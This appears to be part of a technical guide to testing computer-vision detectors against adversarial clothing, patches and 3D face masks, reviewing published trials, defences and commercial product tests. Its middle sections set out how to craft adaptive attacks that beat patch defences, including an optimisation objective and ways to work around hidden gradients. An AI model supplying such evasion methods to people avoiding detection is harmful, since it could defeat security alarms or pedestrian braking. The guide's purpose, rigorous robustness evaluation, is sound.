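This figure changes because neighbouring frames are very similar and many trackers ignore isolated detections to avoid false alarms. The table shows the chance of an alarm under three rules, all assuming a 90% success rate per frame.

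| The alarm needs | 30 independent frames | 10 groups of 3 identical frames | 30 identical frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detection | 96% | 65% | 10% |
| Three detections in any frames | 59% | 65% | 10% |
| Three detections in a row | 2.5% | 65% | 10% |

The wearer of the same garment may be caught in anywhere from 2.5% to 96% of crossings. Correlation between frames can lower or raise this rate. It makes a completely undetected crossing more likely, but it also groups detections into runs, which helps a tracker that requires three in a row. The rate also depends on other settings, such as how long the tracker keeps following someone after it stops detecting them.

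A detector's real misses aren't spread evenly over a crossing either. The thermal coats worked less well from the side than from the front or back, so an intruder who turns a corner may be detectable for a second. This is one reason Zhou and colleagues' outfit hid its wearers in 86% of frames but only 40% of three-second videos.

Reliably converting a per-frame rate into an encounter rate requires a model of these dependencies. It is much simpler to run the complete system with its normal tracker and alarm rule, and count the crossings that raise no alarm. Per-frame rates still help explain why a crossing went undetected.

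### Following up a success

As soon as one garment evades detection, the tester should shift effort towards it, as in the standard's two-phase procedure. In the yard, he could repeat the successful crossing with the same wearer, then with other wearers, then with the second copy of the garment. A garment that works for only one person may depend on its fit, and one that works only on the diagonal route may depend on the camera's position.

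The follow-up also guards against false discoveries. Suppose 20 garments each make 20 independent crossings and all have a true miss rate of 5%. There is a 79% chance that at least one goes undetected three or more times, an apparent miss rate of at least 15%. Selecting a garment for its high miss rate in the old crossings biases the estimate from them upward, so the tester should estimate the rate from the new crossings only.

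The tester should then try to improve the attack, for example by recomputing the pattern for the route where it worked, adjusting the fit, or letting the wearer practise. If the system has a defence, the tester should also try attacks designed to beat it. If a simple change raises the miss rate from 4% to 12%, the claim fails, because it covers any garment of that kind, not just the first version.

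### Common faults

The following faults can make a trial misleading without any of its numbers being wrong.

| Fault | Effect | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of images of a few wearers | The result looks more certain than it is | The number of wearers and the result for each one |
| Frames selected after the trial | The result favours whoever selected them | The selection rule, with its date, and the complete log |
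| A detection threshold lowered for the trial | The system misses fewer people than it will in use | False alarms at the same threshold, and the threshold in normal use |
| No controls | Ordinary misses count as successful attacks | Results for plain, random and camouflage clothing in every condition |
| Garments tested on different days | Weather and light look like effects of the pattern | The order and time of every crossing |

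Trials can reuse wearers, and comparing garments on the same people is good practice, as long as the analysis doesn't treat images of the same person as independent. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) reports physical results averaged over two actors, aged 22 to 28 and between 178 and 188 cm tall. More video frames of these actors wouldn't show how the clothes would work on a shorter or older person.

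Confidence thresholds differ widely between trials. Di and colleagues used 0.25, *AdvReal* used 0.5 and the thermal trial used 0.7. Raising the threshold makes any attack look more successful, because the detector discards more correct boxes. A supplier therefore benefits from lowering the threshold. At 0.10, the yard alarm might detect every volunteer in the trial, but once installed it might also go off for every fox, and the owner would have to raise the threshold again.

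Even careful researchers sometimes omit controls when they add a test condition. Zhu and colleagues used controls in their main comparison, but report results only for the coat with the computed pattern in sunshine, cloud and fog. Di and colleagues photographed the camouflaged car again in the evening, when YOLOv5 missed it in 7.6% of images. They conclude that low light weakens the pattern, which is plausible, but they have no evening photographs of the plain car for comparison. In their drone pictures, detectors labelled the camouflaged car a snowboard, a bottle and a mobile phone, but the paper gives no results for a plain car from the same height.

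### Consent and safe handling

Volunteers should know what the trial is for, who will see the recordings and when the tester will delete them, because people can be identified from video of their face or the way they walk. Agreeing to take part in a trial doesn't include agreeing to let a supplier use the recordings as training data. Volunteers also need to be able to withdraw and have their recordings deleted. A university ethics committee approved the trial by Zhu and colleagues, who blurred faces in the published pictures. A company without such a committee can ask someone outside the project to review the plan.

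The trial shouldn't put anyone at risk if the attack works. For a driver-assistance system, this means using a dummy or a stationary vehicle, because a garment that hides a pedestrian from the detector may stop the car from braking. At a guarded site, the security staff should know when volunteers will be crossing, unless the staff's reaction is part of the test. The tester should close the area or put up signs so that passers-by aren't recorded.

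Testers should number any garments that defeat the system, collect them from volunteers every day, lock them up between sessions, and destroy or securely store them after the trial. A coat with the pattern on the inside needs an obvious label, because otherwise someone could take it home by mistake without anyone noticing. The design files need at least as much protection as the garments, since anyone who has them can make more copies.

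Secrecy achieves little for patterns that are already public, such as those from *AdvReal*, whose code has been released. But a pattern computed on the product under test may work against every customer with the same software, so the supplier should receive it first, with time to fix the problem. ISO/IEC allows summary reports for general readers to omit or generalise sensitive details, such as how to make an instrument or where a particular system is weak. Buyers still need the success rates, conditions, number of wearers and control results, none of which would help anyone make the garment.

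## Testing systems that have a defence

A supplier whose detector fails a trial may add a defence and ask for a retest. Running the same garments again shows only whether the defence stops patterns designed without the defence in mind. An attacker who knows about the defence can design a new pattern to beat it, so the retest has to include these *adaptive attacks*. The assumptions behind a defence are a good guide to where it will fail.

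### What the defences assume

Many defences find and remove a patch before the picture reaches the detector. Some search for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels or areas of high *entropy*, where pixel values are hard to predict. Others use a second neural network trained on pictures of patches. Most then fill the area with black or grey, while *DisPatch* (2025) regenerates the picture with a diffusion model, the type of network used in many image generators. These methods depend on the pattern looking different from the rest of the picture and on enough of the person remaining without it. Clothing can fail the second condition, since blacking out a patterned shirt and trousers would leave the detector with little more than a head, hands and shoes.

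*Adversarial training* adds pictures containing adversarial patterns to the training data, so that the detector learns to find people despite the patterns. It relies on later attacks resembling the ones used in training.

Consistency checks compare two sources of information. *DetectorGuard* (2021) compares the detector's boxes with the output of a classifier built to resist patches, and raises an alert if the classifier finds an object that no box accounts for. A site can also compare an ordinary camera with a thermal one, or a face's position with the body's. These checks can fail if one attack fools both sources. The clothing made of printed colours and metal film evaded the visible-light and thermal detectors together in at least a quarter of images.

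Certified defences come with a mathematical proof. *CrossCert* (2024) distinguishes two guarantees. With certified recovery, the system gives the same answer whatever the patch contains. With certified detection, a patch may change the answer, but the system then raises a warning. Both guarantees hold only for patches up to a stated size. Work on certified image classifiers commonly uses patches that cover about 2% of the picture, according to *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025).

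### What a certificate covers

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) certifies object detectors against a single patch. The software divides the picture with 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines. For each line, it runs the detector twice, blacking out one side and then the other, which adds 120 runs per picture. If a line doesn't touch the patch, one of the two resulting views is patch-free. An object is certifiable if, for every position the patch could take, the detector still finds part of the object in at least one patch-free view.

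Suppose a certificate covers one square patch that takes up 1% of the picture, the size that Xiang and colleagues mainly used. In a picture of 1,000 by 600 pixels, the patch is about 77 pixels wide. A woman in a patterned shirt and trousers walks away from the camera. The pattern covers 60% of the area of her bounding box and 80% of its height.

| Her box, in pixels | Pattern's share of the picture | Height of the pattern | Does the certificate cover her? |
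|---|---|---|---|
| 150 × 400 | 6% | 320 pixels | No: the pattern is six times too large |
| 50 × 133 | 0.7% | 107 pixels | No: the area is small enough, but the pattern doesn't fit in the square |
| 30 × 80 | 0.2% | 64 pixels | Almost certainly not: the pattern fits, but the square can hide nearly all of her |

The certificate would cover a small sticker on her bag if the detector could still find her in the clean views. It would hold for any print and any lighting, because the proof allows the patch to contain any pixel values. It doesn't show whether the outfit would defeat the detector. Certifying a larger patch wouldn't help much, because the masks that remove her clothes also remove most of her. *PatchCensor* (2021) likewise notes that it can be impossible for an image classifier to recover the right answer when the patch hides the critical part of the picture.

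Even for small patches, when the patch could lie on the object itself, Xiang and colleagues certified only 12% to 23% of objects, depending on the detector and the dataset. Splitting the same area into two patches cut the share for one detector from 18% to 5%, although the 5% figure comes from only 200 pictures. The other objects may also be safe, but there is no proof that they are.

Certification also needs pictures in which someone has already labelled the objects. A supplier's certified rate therefore describes results on a test set, and an operator can't use it to tell which people in a live picture the guarantee covers.

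### One outfit against nine defences

*A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* tests defences against a pattern that covers most of the body. The researchers computed the colours pixel by pixel on a 3D model of a person, without trying to make the result look natural. They shifted the pattern slightly at each step to allow for clothes sitting differently on different people. They printed it on fabric and made a shirt and trousers. Two actors wore the outfit and turned in a circle 4 m from the camera.

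The researchers had full access to three versions of Faster R-CNN: one without a defence, one with adversarial training, and one that limits unusually strong signals inside the network. They optimised the pattern against all three together, then tested it on seven other defences without optimising it for them. Most of those seven add a step to an ordinary Faster R-CNN, which the researchers had access to, so the results don't show how well the outfit would work against an unknown detector.

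The outfit succeeded 96.1% of the time against the undefended detector and at least 64.8% of the time against each defended version. The table compares this outfit with one computed using only the undefended detector.

| Defence | Outfit computed without defences | Outfit computed on three versions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 96% |
| Adversarial training | 5% | 65% |
| FNC: limits strong signals in the network | 95% | 98% |
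| APE: limits them in suspicious areas | 92% | 95% |
| LGS: smooths abrupt pixel changes | 28% | 83% |
| IDBD: removes areas by entropy and pixel changes | 25% | 70% |
| Jedi: finds high entropy and paints over it | 79% | 88% |
| UDF: adds a trained frame around the picture | 73% | 81% |
| SAC: segments patches and removes them | 96% | 96% |
| NAPGuard: detects patches with a trained model | 96% | 96% |

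The adversarially trained detector does very well against the outfit in the first column but misses the second outfit in two thirds of frames. A tester who used only the first outfit would have approved it. An outfit computed on this detector alone evaded it in 77% of frames.

SAC and NAPGuard did not change the results at all for these two outfits or for two others, probably because they detected no patch to remove.

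The percentages are less certain than their two decimal places suggest. Every rate is a multiple of 1/128, so each probably comes from 128 frames of the same two people. Chance could easily explain the gap between 65% and 70%, but not the rise from 5% to 65%. The physical test also has no results for plain clothes, so some of the misses might have happened in plain clothes too.

### Training against patches and textures

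Adversarial training held up best in that study, and *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) improves on it. During training, it places a patch at a random position on about half of the objects. It divides each patch into 64 squares and keeps the half with the strongest gradients, where a change affects the detector most. It also adds faint noise to the whole picture, so that the detector learns to resist more than small patches.

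The table shows average precision on digital images. The researchers computed every attack with full access to the defended detector.

| Attack | No defence | Earlier adversarial training | PBCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 95.9% | 95.4% |
| Carried patch of 2019 | 37.3% | 56.1% | 77.6% |
| Repeating texture of 2022 | 0.2% | 30.5% | 60.2% |
| AdvCaT camouflage of 2023 | 0.3% | 39.6% | 56.4% |

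A detector trained on patches alone, without the noise, reached only 1.6% against the repeating texture. Doubling the width of the training patches lowered the result against that texture from 51% to 25%. Li and colleagues suspect that big patches destroy too much of the object for the detector to learn from.

PBCAT is good evidence that training on one kind of attack can help against another. But the earlier method in the table is the same adversarial training that the printed outfit defeated. In the digital tests of the nine-defence study, a pattern computed on that method alone cut its average precision to 6%, far below the 30.5% and 39.6% in the table. This is probably because the pattern didn't have to repeat or look like camouflage. Li and colleagues report no result for PBCAT against a pattern without those constraints, so its 60% could also fall sharply.

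The benefit also varies between detectors. With PBCAT, FCOS reached only 26% against AdvCaT, and DN-DETR only 17% against the repeating texture. Li and colleagues left out the YOLO family because PBCAT starts from an adversarially trained network, and none was available for YOLO. A supplier that claims PBCAT's results for a YOLO product would need its own evidence.

The physical evidence is four existing videos, in which the trained detector found the wearers in most frames. Li and colleagues argue that digital tests are enough because attacks usually weaken when printed. The nine-defence study gives a reason to doubt this, because Jedi ranked first against the combined outfit on digital images but only fifth on the real clothes.

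### What the patch benchmark found

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, used 13 attack methods and 11 detectors to make 94 types of patch, and pasted each type onto 1,000 pictures. Against patches meant to hide people, average precision was 31% without a defence. The best three defences, NutNet, Patch-Agnostic Defense and NAPGuard, raised it to 76% or 77%.

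The patch detector NAPGuard made no difference against the printed outfit. Zheng and colleagues leave printed clothes to future work, so a high score on their benchmark is weak support for a claim about clothing.

Defences that learn from examples can also fail on patches they weren't trained on. SAC reached only 4% against a design called AdvCloak. After retraining on the benchmark's other patches, but not on AdvCloak, it reached 71%. The same retraining raised another patch detector, Adyolo, only from 18% to 22%. A tester should ask which patches the supplier trained on and hold back some designs for the test.

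Suppliers may quote how accurately their software locates patches, but this doesn't measure how well it protects against attacks. NAPGuard located patches most accurately, yet attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, which was only average at locating them. Defences improve detection only slightly against natural-looking patches, so Zheng and colleagues describe these patches as bypassing defences. But the patches do little damage to begin with. With NutNet in place, detectors did better against them (about 81%) than against the bold T-SEA pattern (68%).

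The adaptive attacks bypassed most of the defences. SAC failed easily, while Patch-Agnostic Defense lost little. DIFFender, which uses a diffusion model with random steps, resisted the attacks better than NutNet. Zheng and colleagues conclude that defences are relatively robust if they are complex or random, or if they target a property that every effective patch needs. Targeting such a property is the best reason for confidence, since removing it would weaken the patch. However, Jedi targets one such property, high entropy, and the printed outfit defeated it 88% of the time.

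### A test in four steps

The tester starts by rerunning old attacks on the product with its defence on and then off. An attack that fails both times provides no evidence about the defence. If the supplier won't let the tester switch the defence off, the tester can check whether the patterns work on a public detector.

Next, the tester enlarges the covered area, from a patch to a shirt and then a full outfit. The nine-defence study shows why this step must be combined with the following one. The researchers widened a patch by half, making its area 2.25 times as large. The detector with the FNC defence kept an average precision above 60% when the patch had been computed without the defence, but the defence's benefit disappeared when the patch had been computed on the defended detector. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) describes a digital attack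 that chooses the patch size for each picture using only the detector's scores, so an attacker may not need the model's internals to exploit size.

The third step is to optimise against the defence itself. The program that computes the pattern now minimises

average of C(d(x, t(p))) + w × R(x, t(p)) over pictures x and random changes t

Here d is the picture after the defence has processed it, C is the detector's confidence, R is how strongly the defence reacts to pattern p, and w is a weight. The program searches for patterns that hide the person without triggering the defence. Adversarial training produces no separate reaction, so the second term disappears.

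Computing a patch against the detector with its defence in place can reverse the conclusion about that defence. With LGS, detectors scored 72% on average against the benchmark's ready-made patches. But when Li and colleagues computed the carried patch of 2019 against a detector with LGS, the detector scored 24%, less than the 37% without any defence.

Finally, the tester tries patterns computed for one defence against the others, and patterns computed for several defences together. In the physical study, the outfit made for FNC succeeded against adversarial training only 8% of the time, while the outfit made for adversarial training succeeded against FNC 47% of the time. The combined outfit succeeded 65% of the time against adversarial training and 98% against FNC. Transfer between defences matters most when the supplier keeps its defence secret, because the tester can then compute patterns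 on public defences of the same kind.

The strongest patterns from each step go into the physical trial with the usual controls.

### When a defence only hides information

An adaptive attack can fail because the defence works or because the attack couldn't get useful gradients. Researchers call the second case *gradient masking* or *obfuscated gradients*. For instance, a defence that makes a hard yes-or-no decision gives no gradient to follow, although a pattern that defeats it may still exist. A few checks help tell the two cases apart.

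| Check | Sign that the defence only hides information |
|---|---|
| Compare white-box and transferred attacks | The transferred attack does better, although a white-box attacker could have used it too |
| Compare gradients with random search | Random search finds better patterns |
| Remove the limits on area and colour | The attack still fails when it can change every pixel of the person |
| Run the optimisation for longer, from new starting points | Results jump about or never improve |

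In PBCAT's tests, two kinds of patch computed on an undefended Faster R-CNN left the trained detector with an average precision of 86% and 91%, while a patch computed directly on the trained detector lowered it to 78%. This order is reassuring because a direct attack should be stronger than one computed on another model.

The evidence for Patch-Agnostic Defense is less convincing. The defence relies on a large segmentation model whose gradients Zheng and colleagues couldn't use, so they attacked it by requiring the patch to blend in with its surroundings instead. This attack may have been too weak. The evidence for DIFFender is open to a similar doubt, because the defence's random steps make the gradients noisy.

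If a defence hides its gradients, a tester can calculate them using a smooth approximation of the step that hides them, while still running the real defence to measure the result. If the defence is random, averaging the gradients over many runs removes much of the noise. The tester can also use a search that needs only the system's scores, not its gradients. If all these attacks fail too, the defence's robustness is much more believable.

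### The cost on ordinary scenes

A defence that removes part of the picture can also remove people. The table shows the average precision of Faster R-CNN without any attack. The first column comes from the supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, and the second from the nine-defence study, which rendered people in clothes with random patterns.

| Defence | Ordinary photographs | People in random patterns |
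|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | 88.5% |
| SAC | 96.9% | 48.5% |
| NAPGuard | 96.9% | 87.4% |
| LGS | 92.8% | 89.2% |
| Jedi | 93.5% | 88.7% |

SAC does not seem to reduce detection performance on ordinary photographs, but it nearly halves the average precision for people in bold clothes, probably because it mistakes the clothes for patches. Patch-Agnostic Defense had a similar problem in the benchmark's physical test, where it sometimes removed people as if they were patches. Tests on ordinary scenes therefore need volunteers in floral dresses, football shirts and high-visibility jackets.

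Average precision combines missed people and false detections, which have different consequences. The tester should run the same ordinary footage with and without the defence, at the threshold the product will use, and count the two kinds of error separately.

Defences that raise warnings need a third count, of false alerts. Xiang and colleagues found that DetectorGuard gave false alerts on 1.4% to 5.2% of clean images. At that rate, a yard camera checking one image a second would produce about 1,200 to 4,500 false alerts a day. An empty yard would probably cause fewer, but guards would soon ignore the alerts even if there were only a tenth as many.

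Slow defences can also miss people. Patch-Agnostic Defense took about 30 seconds per image in the benchmark, long enough for an intruder to cross the yard between two pictures. ObjectSeeker lowers average precision by only about one percentage point, but Xiang and colleagues needed eight graphics processors and further optimisation to reach 25 pictures a second. The tester should therefore measure speed and accuracy on the hardware the supplier will install.

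## What tests on products in use have found

Researchers, suppliers and clothing brands use "real-world" for tests that have little in common. The term can describe running a public detector on a recording of a volunteer in a car park, or testing a police camera in use by officers. The table separates four kinds of evidence. A *commercial programming interface* is an online service that receives a picture from a customer's software and returns a score or a decision.

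| Kind of evidence | What the test includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Open model, filmed object | Print, cloth, light and movement | The product's model, camera and alarm rule |
| Commercial programming interface | The supplier's model | The supplier's camera and any checks across several frames |
| Purchased device | Camera, model and built-in checks | The site's settings, lighting and staff |
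| Installed system with its operators | The whole chain at one site | Other sites and later software |

Nearly all the clothing trials described so far are of the first kind.

### The DAP patch and smart cameras

The dynamic adversarial patch (DAP) is a natural-looking T-shirt print designed to keep working when the cloth creases. In the abstract of *DAP*, Guesmi, Ding and colleagues (2023) report a 65% success rate in physical tests against YOLOv3-tiny, a small detector for devices with little computing power, which they describe as "deployed in edge-based smart cameras". An edge camera runs the detector itself instead of sending video to a server, so the result looks like evidence about a device.

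In the paper's more modest experiment, one person moved around about 3 m from a camera, wearing DAP in one video and an older patch in another. The researchers labelled each frame for whether the patch was visible and whether YOLOv3-tiny detected the person. They do not name a smart camera, so the result belongs in the first row of the table.

The 65% doesn't appear in the results section either. The main figure there is 92%, which Guesmi and colleagues describe as the share of missed detections that the patch caused. But the labels show only that the patch was visible in those frames. If it was visible in 92% of all frames, a print with no effect would have produced the same figure. The wearer covered the patch with his hand for part of the time, which could have provided a baseline, but the main paper gives no frame counts, so readers can't compare detection with the patch covered and uncovered.

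The digital tests are more informative. Simulated creases raised YOLOv3-tiny's average precision from 10% to 69% against the older patch, but only from 7% to 15% against DAP. These results support designing patterns for creased cloth. They don't give a failure rate for any camera on sale.

### Commercial face services and devices

There is much better evidence for AT3D, a 3D-printed surface pasted onto the attacker's face. In *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023) made one for each of 50 attacker-target pairs and tested them on online services and four devices: two phones with colour and depth cameras, and two access-control units that also had infrared cameras.

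| Products | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition services from Amazon, Face++ and Tencent | Average similarity to the target, without and with AT3D | 22% → 82%; 8.5% → 84%; 24% → 75% |
| Anti-spoofing services FaceID, SenseID, Tencent and Aliyun | Attacks taken for genuine | 46, 48, 41 and 48 of 50 |
| First device | Attackers accepted as the target | 23 of 50 |
| Three other devices | Attackers accepted as the target | 6, 7 and 3 of 10 |

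The order of the results within each row is deliberately unrelated to the order of the names. For the recognition services, an average doesn't show how many attackers would have passed, because that depends on the customer's threshold. The anti-spoofing results are clearer, with APCERs of 82% to 96% for this species.

The first device accepted 23 of 50 attackers, an IAPAR of 46%. It matched 33 of the 50 to the target, and its anti-spoofing stopped ten of those, or about 30%. The online services caught 4% to 18% from a picture alone, so the device's depth camera may have helped.

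The other devices were each tested with only ten pairs, which is too few to rank them. Seven successes in ten are consistent with a true rate of about 40% to 89%, and three in ten with about 11% to 60%. Yang and colleagues also don't state how many tries each attacker had.

AT3D may work partly as an ordinary partial mask, because the program starts with a model of the target's own eyes and nose and then alters it. In digital tests on one commercial service, starting from the target's face instead of random noise raised the success rate from 45% to 85%. The physical tests did not include an unaltered 3D copy of the target's features as a control, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the program's changes. A FIDO certificate may not help a buyer judge this risk, because the tests behind it probably leave out attacks that need this much expertise.

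The team did not name the makers or versions of the devices, so nobody outside it can check whether the suppliers have fixed them. Online services can change without being renamed, so results published in March 2023 are poor evidence of how they behave now. Leonenkova and colleagues fooled a more recent purchased device, a camera, with a phone screen, but their test involved only five people.

### How far laboratory attacks carry over to cars

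Nobody appears to have tested a range of published clothing attacks on several commercial cameras. The nearest comparison is *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), which tested stickers designed to stop a car's camera recognising a stop sign or a 25 mph speed limit sign. It used four cars from model years 2023 and 2024, drawn from a list of five models: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

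The researchers used two public detectors to compute three published attacks. With the signs that each car supports, this gave 30 combinations, and they drove past each one three times. All the cars recognised the unaltered signs every time. Two of the 30 combinations worked, both in all three runs, for a success rate of 6.7%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks transferred to other models.

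Wang and colleagues had to rebuild the attacks because the original designers hadn't released their code. The rebuilt versions succeeded 60% to 99% of the time on the models they were made for, so poor copying doesn't explain the difference.

The published transfer rates were poor predictors of which attack would work. An attack from 2022 had a reported transfer rate of 90% and had already fooled one unnamed commercial car, yet it failed in all ten combinations in which it was tested. One of the two successes came from a 2018 attack with a reported rate of 19%. Both successes involved the stop sign and the same car.

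Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory is one reason for the low rate. In three of the four cars, a sign shown for one second and then hidden stayed in memory for at least a minute, until the car drove past its position. A sticker can hide a sign from such a car only if it works at every moment when the camera could detect the sign. When success is measured this way, the success rates of some attacks fall from about 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker has full access to the model. Similarly, a patterned shirt would have to work the whole time its wearer is in view of a yard alarm that needs only one detection.

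However, memory can't be the whole explanation, because the car that failed had it and the one car without it resisted all six stop-sign attacks. Differences between the cars' detectors probably mattered too.

The failures to transfer are also uncertain. Three drives without a success are consistent with a true success rate of up to 63%, and all the drives took place at 5 mph on sunny afternoons. The paper estimates that its results apply to at least 33% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts every car sold by five brands, but the team tested only one model from each of four brands.

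The team reported the two failures to the manufacturer and agreed not to identify the car, so owners can't tell from the paper whether their car is affected or whether an update has fixed the problem.

### Reflective clothing and automatic braking

Ordinary clothing can cause worse failures than most of these attacks. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, tested automatic braking for pedestrians on the 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester. In the tests, reported in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025), each car drove at 25 mph in the dark toward an adult dummy crossing the road. The dummy wore black clothes, white clothes, a reflective jacket over black, or black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints.

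The table shows the average reduction in speed before impact for cars using low beams, as reported in IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). A value of 100% means the car always stopped in time. US federal guidance recommends 20 lux of light at a crossing.

| Car | Light at the crossing | Black | White | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
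| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |
| Subaru Forester | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Subaru Forester | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| Subaru Forester | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

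The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of 55 runs, the Mazda in 88% of 59, and the Subaru in one of 53. When the dummy wore black and high beams were the only lighting, the Honda slowed by 40% and the Mazda by 68%.

The strips are the clearest case of clothing causing a failure. At 20 lux, the Mazda slowed by 84% for a dummy in black clothes, but not at all when the dummy wore the same clothes with strips added. Strips like these help human drivers recognise a walking person, but Kidd and Spivey suspect that the software detected separate bright pieces instead of one body. Radar didn't reliably prevent the failure, since two of the three cars had it, including at least one of the two that failed with the strips.

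The researchers made up to three runs with the dummy crossing from each side and stopped early when the results were consistent, so each percentage comes from at most six runs. Small differences in the table may be due to chance. The zeros for the strips are more convincing because they appear at every light level in both cars.

The strips were on black clothes, whereas road workers usually wear them on bright orange or yellow. The American motoring organisation AAA (2025) tested real high-visibility workwear (Class 3 under the US standard) with a 2024 Honda Accord and a 2025 Toyota Camry, Chevrolet Malibu and Tesla Model 3. By day, the workwear did no harm, and the cars avoided the dummy in 95% of runs. At night, its effects ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. Both studies found that reflective clothing can make some cars perform worse.

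Car makers were already working on night-time braking when IIHS published its results, because IIHS safety ratings now give it more weight. AAA found that cars avoided 60% of night-time collisions in its 2025 tests, compared with none in 2019. But AAA didn't test the three models that IIHS did, so its figures don't show whether Honda or Mazda has corrected the problem with the strips.

Test procedures may contribute to such failures. The adult and child dummies in the standard IIHS test wear black shirts and blue trousers, and Kidd and Spivey warn that standardised mannequins may encourage makers to design for a narrow range of appearances. A camera trial that included computed patterns but no workwear could have the same weakness. An intruder at a warehouse, for example, might wear a reflective vest just to look like staff.

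### Garments sold for privacy

Several brands now sell clothing that is supposed to confuse cameras. The table lists the makers' claims and prices, taken from Digital Trends, and an obvious doubt about each design. The last row comes from *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?*, the Shared Security Podcast's August 2026 interview with the researcher Bill Swearingen.

| Garment | Intended effect | Price or funding | Doubt |
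|---|---|---|---|
| Faception, by Urban Privacy | Printed faces give the software false faces to process | T-shirts from €35, hoodies from €65 | The software may still find the real face |
| Knitwear by Cap_able | YOLO detectors label the wearer as an animal or a small figure | Crop tops from €560, hoodie €620 | A face recogniser may use a separate face detector |
| Urban Ghost coat, by Urban Privacy | Infrared lamps around the hood overwhelm night-vision cameras | Experimental | Other cameras may be unaffected |
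| noRecognition, by Swearingen | Patterns stop software recognising people and vehicles | Over $130,000 raised on Kickstarter | The published successes are his own claims |

The T-shirt study by Ibsen and colleagues supports the first doubt, because face detectors usually found the wearer's real face as well as the printed one. A watchlist system that checks every face would therefore still check the wearer's.

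The designers' case rests on more than whether the clothes work. The Week's *Adversarial clothing could be the new trend* quotes Rachele Didero, the founder of Cap_able, who argues that people can refuse cookies on a website but "citizens don't have the possibility in the physical world to opt out". Nicole Scheller of Urban Privacy adds that eye-catching clothes draw attention to surveillance, and they can do so even if every camera recognises the wearer.

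Researcher Jennifer Bell told The Guardian that adversarial clothing products have had no independent real-world testing, according to Digital Trends. *Can fashion beat facial recognition?* (Yaacov, 2026) reports experts' warnings that the effect varies with the system and the conditions. People who can't opt out of facial recognition have good reason to want such clothing. But relying on it is riskiest for those who would behave differently if they knew the camera could identify them, such as someone attending a protest.

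#### Bill Swearingen's tests

Swearingen, a cybersecurity executive, makes the most ambitious claims. He presented his work in 2026 at Black Hat, a security conference, while raising money for his clothing. According to Fast Company Middle East, he promises patterns that can scramble 11 computer-vision models. Cybercrime Magazine (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that he spent a year running about 31 million tests and says he can now produce working patterns on demand.

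Thirty-one million tests in a year is about one a second, so nearly all of them must have run on a computer. The number measures the length of his search, not how often a person wearing the clothes goes undetected. If he chose the patterns by testing them on the same 11 models he cites as evidence, their success on those models also doesn't show much about whether they would work on others.

In Swearingen's first public test, at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas, he and the media company Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a pattern and drove it past a Flock surveillance camera, according to TechSpot. The test at least used an installed commercial camera, which most academic papers don't. Swearingen said the test had proved the pattern effective, and Donut Media planned to release the video later.

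To judge this test, a reader would need to know what the camera's software should have reported, how many times the car passed, and what happened when it passed without the pattern. If the car passed only once, a success would be consistent with a true success rate as low as 5%. A flat car door doesn't crease or swing like a shirt, so the test is weak evidence about the clothing.

The camera still records a person wearing the pattern. An alarm that misses an intruder has failed for good, but somebody can watch stored video or search it again later with better software. A garment that works at the time may therefore not protect its wearer's privacy for long.

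### What follows for an untested installation

Suppose a hospital learns that a printed shirt hides its wearers from a public YOLO model, but its own cameras run unknown software that nobody has tested with such a shirt. That finding is a good reason to test the cameras, but it doesn't establish their miss rate. Wei and colleagues call transfer to unknown commercial systems a central challenge for designers of face patterns, and the traffic-sign study shows how much effectiveness attacks can lose in transfer. The hospital can't use that study's 6.7% as an estimate of its own risk, because it comes from older attacks on a different task.

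Results from a competitor's product don't help much in predicting how another product will perform. In one study, one car out of four failed the sign tests, and in another, one out of three handled the reflective strips. The products in each study were sold for the same purpose at about the same time.

Reports of failed attacks on other products are weak evidence that those products can resist such attacks, because the two sign attacks that worked would have been easy to miss in a smaller study.

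There is less evidence from installed systems than from any other kind of test. Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026) tested designed disguises against live face recognition and concluded that digital attacks don't capture the complexity of live use. The National Physical Laboratory's test at police deployments is a good model, but its volunteers weren't trying to avoid recognition. Neither study gives a rate the hospital could use for patterned clothing in front of its own cameras and guards.

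The hospital can get a first answer from an inexpensive test in which ten members of staff each walk past a camera twice, once in the printed shirt and once in a plain one, in random order. Suppose the system finds everyone in the plain shirt but misses five people in the printed one. If the print had no effect, all five misses would happen with the printed shirt only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵), so the hospital should call in the supplier and plan a full trial. If the system finds all ten people in the printed shirt, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26%.

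## Deciding whether the evidence supports a safety claim

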